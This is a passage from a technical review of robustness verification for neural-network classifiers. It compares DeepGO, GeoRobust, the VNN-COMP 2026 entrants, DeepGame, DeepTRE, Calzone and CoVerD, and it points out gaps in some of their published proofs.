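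DeepAgn also reported much larger safe radii than POPQORN. With 4 frames and the simple network, the average radius was 0.1336 for DeepAgn and 0.0328 for POPQORN, although POPQORN took only 1.3 seconds. The main text does not specify how many inputs DeepAgn varied, which affects the comparison because the safe radius is usually larger when fewer pixels can change.

In two further case studies, Zhang and colleagues varied only a few inputs. One study used a sound classifier and changed seven of the 8,000 values in a one-second recording. They give 0.1591 as the exact maximum safe radius, but also describe the network as safe at 0.2. If both numbers measure the same thing, one of them is wrong. The other study used a network that reads scanned words. Changing six pixels by about 0.06 made it read an "R" as a "B". Zhang and colleagues confirm that the running time grows exponentially with the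 number of pixels.

This kind of search is better used on a few numbers that control the whole image. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* with GeoRobust, a tool from a team that again includes Ruan and Huang. GeoRobust searches over rotation, scaling, and horizontal and vertical shifts, which can change every pixel but give the search only four dimensions. On ResNet50, a large ImageNet classifier, it found the worst combination in a few seconds on average, and Wang and colleagues used it to compare 18 ImageNet models. These results are much stronger evidence than DeepGO's own tests that black-box search can work on large networks.

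GeoRobust chooses where to search without K. It repeatedly cuts promising regions into thirds and evaluates the network at the centre of each new region. In the worst case this becomes a full grid search, with up to 3^(nD) evaluations if it cuts each of n dimensions D times. With four dimensions and three cuts in each, that is 531,441 evaluations. However, its lower bound relies on an estimated slope, so a "safe" verdict has the same weakness as DeepGO's. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) also combines Lipschitz optimisation with linear approximations for geometric changes.

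### What general verifiers can handle in 2026

The leading general verifiers took a different approach from DeepGO. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools, none of them DeepGO or DeepAgn. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates linear upper and lower bounds on the values inside the network, layer by layer. If the bounds on the output are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases, for example by whether a certain ReLU neuron is active, and tightens the bounds in each case. It derives the bounds from the network's weights, so it does not have to guess a Lipschitz constant from samples.

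The main track had 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property held in 1,982 cases and finding counterexamples in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

One set of problems uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and lets anywhere from one to all 150,528 input values vary. Others use image classifiers with several million parameters and thousands of varying inputs. The properties tested include whether a classifier keeps the right label, whether a controller for a small aircraft is stable, whether power flow in an electricity grid stays within limits, and whether an object detector still finds an object.

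SobolBox was the entry most like DeepGO. It treats the network as a black box, samples it widely and then refines the most promising points. It came twelfth and settled 559 problems. Its developer acknowledges that its "safe" verdicts are unsound, because sampling can miss the true extremes.

These results do not show that α,β-CROWN would solve DeepGO's MNIST problems faster, because when all pixels vary, the competition usually allows only tiny changes, such as one brightness step out of 255, whereas DeepGO let a few pixels range from black to white. But the competition also includes networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu and image generators with five inputs and up to 68 million parameters. Black-box tools are therefore no longer the only ones that attempt large networks with few inputs.

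General verifiers still have limits. The competition's problems on vision transformers use two photograph classifiers that have at most 76,000 parameters each and get only about 60% of ordinary test images right. Even networks trained to be easy to verify can take too long. On six such image classifiers, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 problems unsolved after 1,000 seconds each, including 14% of those for the hardest network.

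## DeepGame and DeepTRE: the smallest change that alters a decision

DeepGO bounds a network's output over a fixed set of inputs. DeepGame and DeepTRE, two tools from overlapping teams, instead bound the maximum safe radius, which is how far an input must move before its label changes.

Any adversarial example gives an upper bound on the safe radius. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) shows a traffic sign that a network classified as "go right or straight". A change of length 0.88 switched the classification to "go left or straight", so the safe radius of that image is at most 0.88. A lower bound is harder to get because it requires proving that no adversarial example lies within that distance. DeepGO could find the radius indirectly, by testing larger and larger boxes until one fails, but DeepGame and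 DeepTRE search for it directly.

The smallest change that alters a decision depends on how one measures distance. DeepGame's guarantees cover the L1 (the sum of all the changes), L2 (the straight-line distance) and L∞ (the largest single change) distances. DeepTRE uses the L0 distance, which counts the changed pixels regardless of how much each one changes.

### DeepGame: a grid in place of a continuous space

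DeepGame checks only a grid of inputs around the image, each differing from the image by a whole number of steps of size τ in every pixel. With n pixels and the L2 distance, a grid cell has diagonal D = √n · τ, so every input lies within D/2 of some grid point.

Lipschitz continuity lets a grid point stand for the inputs around it. Suppose the network gives grid point p the label a, and let g(p) be the gap between its confidence in a and its confidence in the strongest rival. If the confidence in each label b has Lipschitz constant K_b, the gap shrinks by at most K_a + K_b for each unit of distance. The label therefore cannot change within D/2 of p if

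D/2 ≤ g(p) / (K_a + K_b) for every rival label b.

Wu and colleagues prove that if this condition holds at every grid point in the region, the distance F to the nearest adversarial grid point is a good estimate of the true radius r:

F − D/2 ≤ r ≤ F.

The error grows with the number of pixels. For the 784 pixels of a full-size MNIST image, a step of 0.1 gives an error of up to 1.4. A step of one brightness level out of 255 brings this down to about 0.055, but then each pixel has 256 possible values.

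The theorem has a more basic problem, though no published critique seems to raise it. By the paper's own definitions, the condition can hold only in a region where the label never changes. Suppose the condition holds everywhere and some grid point has a different label from the original. On a path from the original to that point in steps of τ, two neighbouring grid points must have different labels, so the label changes no more than τ/2 from one of them. But the condition implies that each keeps its label out to D/2, which is more than τ/2 when at least two pixels can vary, and this is a contradiction. For the L2 distance, the error bound therefore applies only where there is no adversarial example to measure the distance to.

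The condition is still useful for lower bounds. If it holds at every grid point needed to cover a smaller ball around the image, that ball is safe, and its radius is a valid lower bound. This requires valid Lipschitz constants, which Wu and colleagues suggest taking from other tools, including DeepGO. However, DeepGO's own estimates of K come without a guarantee.

### The two-player game

Even a coarse grid has far too many points to check one by one. DeepGame organises the search as a turn-based game between two players. It first divides the image into features, which are non-overlapping groups of pixels. It can group pixels by how strongly they affect the network's output, or with an image-processing method that does not use the network. Player I picks a feature, and Player II raises or lowers one value in it by τ. The game ends when the label changes or the image leaves the region, and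 the score is the distance from the original image.

In the cooperative form, both players want a low score, so perfect play leads to the nearest adversarial grid point. In the competitive form, Player I wants a high score and picks the features that are hardest to attack. The result measures how much an attacker must change the image when someone else chooses which parts may change.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a picture of a cat, counting changed pixels for simplicity. An attacker who can change pixels anywhere in the picture needs only two changes to alter the label. An attacker limited to one feature needs three changes in the sky or the cat, four in the trees and five in the grass. If that attacker is allowed at most four changes, they can alter the label through any feature except the grass.

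DeepGame finds the upper bounds in both forms of the game with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many partly random games, spends more time on promising moves and keeps the best adversarial example so far. It finds the lower bounds by systematic search. In the cooperative game, it uses A* search, which ranks each image by its distance from the original plus a minimum for the distance still needed to change the label. That minimum is the confidence gap divided by the Lipschitz constants. The lower bound rises when A* has checked every sequence of moves up to a certain length without finding a change of label. In the competitive game, DeepGame uses alpha-beta pruning, a standard method in chess programs that skips moves which cannot affect the result.

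The A* argument works for L1 distances but has a gap for L2. Under L2, changing one pixel by two steps moves the image 2τ from the original, while changing two pixels by one step each moves it about 1.41τ. Images reached in the same number of moves can therefore be at different distances from the original, although the method assumes they are equally far. Adding the distance travelled to the distance remaining can also overestimate the final distance, so A* may return an adversarial example that is not the nearest. This is again a check by hand and not a published finding.

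In the main MNIST experiment, Wu and colleagues ran the cooperative game on an image of a "4" and measured L2 distance. After a few iterations, the lower bound on the true radius was 0.012 and the upper bound was 2.84, almost 240 times larger. A distance of 0.012 amounts to changing one pixel by about three brightness levels out of 255, while a distance of 2.84 requires changes to at least nine pixels. Each round of A* took minutes at first and hours once the tree had grown. With a fixed amount of search, the gap between the bounds widened as more pixels were allowed to vary.

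The bounds were closer together in a competitive game on a small colour photograph of a ship, divided into ten features. After three iterations, Wu and colleagues concluded that every feature was open to attack at L2 distances above 1.75, and that at least one feature was still robust at 0.48.

Both bounds converge in theory, because the game is finite. But the game grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and Wu and colleagues estimate that its tree has roughly 1000²⁰ nodes even for small images. In practice, users will nearly always have to stop DeepGame before the bounds converge. It is an anytime algorithm, so they can stop it at any moment and keep the bounds reached so far.

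### DeepTRE: how many pixels have to change?

Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced a tool called L0-TRE in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, and renamed it DeepTRE in the shorter version they presented at IJCAI in 2019. They argue that the L0 distance suits physical attacks, such as a sticker on a street sign, which alter only a small part of an image. They also cite an experiment in which nearly all of the 349 participants could still recognise images with up to about 5.6% of the pixels distorted, or 44 pixels of an MNIST digit.

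DeepTRE's main output is what Ruan and colleagues call global robustness, the average maximum safe radius over a set of test images. This average can hide fragile images, although they describe it as capturing the worst case. For example, two images with radii of 1 and 9 give a global robustness of 5.

The algorithm starts with t = 1 and goes through these steps for each image:

1. List every set of t pixels. A 14 × 14 image has 196 sets of one pixel, 19,110 sets of two and about 1.2 million sets of three.
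2. For each set, try a grid of brightness values and leave all other pixels unchanged. In the main tests the spacing was 0.25, which gives four values per pixel and 4ᵗ combinations per set.
3. Record the combination that lowers the confidence in the original label the most, and rank the sets by the size of that loss.
4. Look at the single image with the largest loss. If it keeps its label, raise the lower bound to t. If it does not, t changed pixels are enough to alter the label, and the search ends.
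5. For the upper bound, apply the changes from the top-ranked sets one after another until the label changes. Then undo any changes that turn out to be unnecessary and count the pixels that remain.
6. Increase t by one and repeat.

All the grid images for a given t are known in advance, so a graphics processor can evaluate them in large batches. This made the tool 38 times as fast on an MNIST network and 93 times as fast on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

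Ruan and colleagues tested a classifier for 14 × 14 MNIST digits on 5,300 images. At t = 1, the midpoint between the average lower and upper bounds was 1.97 pixels, and each image took less than 0.1 seconds. Raising t to at most 3 gave a final value of 2.1 pixels, so the estimate at t = 1 was off by less than 7%. On one of the hardest images, the first upper bound was 27 pixels, but raising t from 1 to 2 reduced the uncertainty from 26 to 1.

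It isn't entirely clear whether the 2.1 is the distance to the nearest adversarial example or the largest safe distance. If changing two pixels can alter the label and changing one cannot, the first is two pixels and the second is one. Ruan and colleagues use these two definitions of the radius interchangeably. The difference hardly matters for continuous distances, but here it is one pixel out of about two.

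Ruan and colleagues also ran DeepTRE on five ImageNet classifiers, using one photograph and only t = 1. For AlexNet, the bounds met at 2 pixels, because the search found no one-pixel change that altered the decision but found a two-pixel change that did. For VGG-16, a deeper network, they report a robustness of 15. At t = 1, however, the search can rule out only one-pixel changes, so the nearest adversarial example could be as close as two pixels. They observe that the deeper network of each similar pair was less robust, but one photograph is too little evidence for a general rule.

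DeepTRE also works well as an attack. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it altered the label by changing 2.62 pixels on average, fewer than any of the five methods it was compared with. On MNIST, it needed about as many pixels as the best of the five and was 18 to 1,050 times as fast as the four for which Ruan and colleagues compare speeds.

### A gap in the lower-bound proof

Step 4 of DeepTRE checks only the image with the largest loss of confidence, on the assumption that if this image keeps its label, all the others do too. That assumption is false for classifiers with more than two labels. The proof in the long version relies on it as well. The argument is that if an adversarial example exists, the top-ranked image has lost at least as much confidence and so must also have changed its label.

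Suppose a network with three labels gives the original image a confidence of 0.90 in the first label, and the search produces these two images:

| | First label | Second label | Third label | Loss in first label | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | first label |
| Image B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 | second label |

Image A has the larger loss, so DeepTRE checks A, finds the label unchanged and raises the lower bound, even though image B is an adversarial example. The label changes only when a single other label gets more confidence than the original, and in image A the lost confidence is split between two other labels. With only two labels, the lost confidence cannot be split, so the proof's step is valid in that case. This counterexample was constructed to check the proof and does not come from the literature.

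The repair is to rank the images by margin, which is the confidence in the original label minus the highest confidence in any other label, and to raise the lower bound only if the smallest margin is positive. Here the margins are 0.10 for A and −0.10 for B, so the test would detect that B's label has changed. The repair needs almost no extra computation, since the network has already computed all the confidences.

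A positive margin at every grid point does not prove that the margin is positive between them. Ruan and colleagues prove a limit on the error that the grid causes, but step 4 does not use it. With a spacing of 0.25, a pixel's value can be up to 0.125 from the nearest grid value. If the margin has Lipschitz constant K, then at t = 1 the margin on the grid must exceed 0.125K to prove safety. A margin is never more than 1, so this is possible only if K is below 8.

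Neither problem affects the upper bounds, because each bound comes with an actual adversarial example. The lower bounds and the estimates based on them, such as the 1.97 and 2.1 for MNIST, may be too high. For AlexNet, the two-pixel example is certain, but the claim that one pixel is not enough depends on the flawed test. The published experiments do not measure how often the test goes wrong.

### Exact verifiers for a few pixels

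Even with a correct test, DeepTRE cannot raise t very far. The number of pixel sets in a 28 × 28 image grows by a factor of more than 100 with almost every added pixel:

| Changed pixels (t) | Sets to check |
|---|---|
| 1 | 784 |
| 2 | 306,936 |
| 3 | 80 million |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10¹² |
| 6 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ |

At t = 4, with four brightness values per pixel, DeepTRE would need about 4 × 10¹² network evaluations for a single image.

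Later verifiers avoid most of this work by checking many sets at once. Calzone, a verifier from 2023, uses the fact that if a network keeps its label whatever values a block of pixels takes, it also keeps its label when only some of those pixels change. Calzone's largest blocks have 99 pixels, and each contains about 3.8 million sets of four. The verifier must choose blocks so that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one of them. Mathematicians call such a collection a covering design. With seven points, for example, these seven blocks contain all 21 pairs: 123, 146, 157, 247, 256, 345 and 367.

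Each block is an input box like those DeepGO analyses, but with far too many varying pixels for a nested search. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) explain in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* that Calzone passes the block to GPUPoly, a fast and sound verifier that computes linear bounds on the network's neurons. GPUPoly sometimes fails to prove a safe block safe, so Calzone splits the block into smaller ones when GPUPoly fails. If a block is down to t pixels and GPUPoly still fails, an exact solver determines whether it is safe. The answer is therefore exact for the given t, and running the verifier with increasing t gives the exact safe radius in pixels. Unlike DeepTRE, Calzone needs access to the network's weights.

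Calzone often failed to finish within five hours at t = 5, mainly because its coverings had too many blocks. Shapira and colleagues built a faster successor, CoVerD, with coverings from projective geometry. These are very efficient but exist only for certain numbers of points, which rarely match the number of pixels in an image. CoVerD therefore starts with a covering of too many points and deletes the surplus, which leaves blocks of different sizes. One covering for t = 5 starts with 1,508,598 points and blocks of 88,741. After CoVerD cuts it down to 784 pixels, the average block has about 46. The full covering would take 124 GB of memory, so CoVerD generates the blocks one at a time.

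On images that turned out to be robust, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone at t = 4 and 5.1 times as fast at t = 5. It also proved some images safe against any change of six pixels, within 42 minutes.

CoVerD still does some unnecessary work because GPUPoly lets all the pixels in a block change together, although an attacker may change only t of them. *Tight Robustness Certification through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) takes this limit into account when computing the bounds. In the paper's example, a neuron computes 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃, where each input lies between −1 and 1 and at most two of the three may change. Its value for the original input is 3.95. Changing y₁, y₂ or y₃ alone can lower this by at most 1.4, 3 or 11.55, respectively. GPUPoly subtracts all three amounts and gets a lower bound of −12, while the new method subtracts only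 the two largest and gets −10.6. Carried through the rest of this small network, the tighter bounds raise the lower bound on the output from −1 to 0.05, which proves that the output stays positive.

The method is named after the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the allowed inputs. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, so no method can give a better bound for the linear function itself. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen also tried a simpler shape with nearly the same volume as the hull. This shape gave a bound of −19.15 for the same neuron, worse than the plain box.

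On the hardest problems from CoVerD's tests, the new bounds made the verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16. It was slower on some easy problems, which both versions solved within minutes. The bounds are not enough without the covering designs. When Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen applied the bounds alone to whole CIFAR-10 images with one changed pixel, they proved none of the 61 robust images safe.
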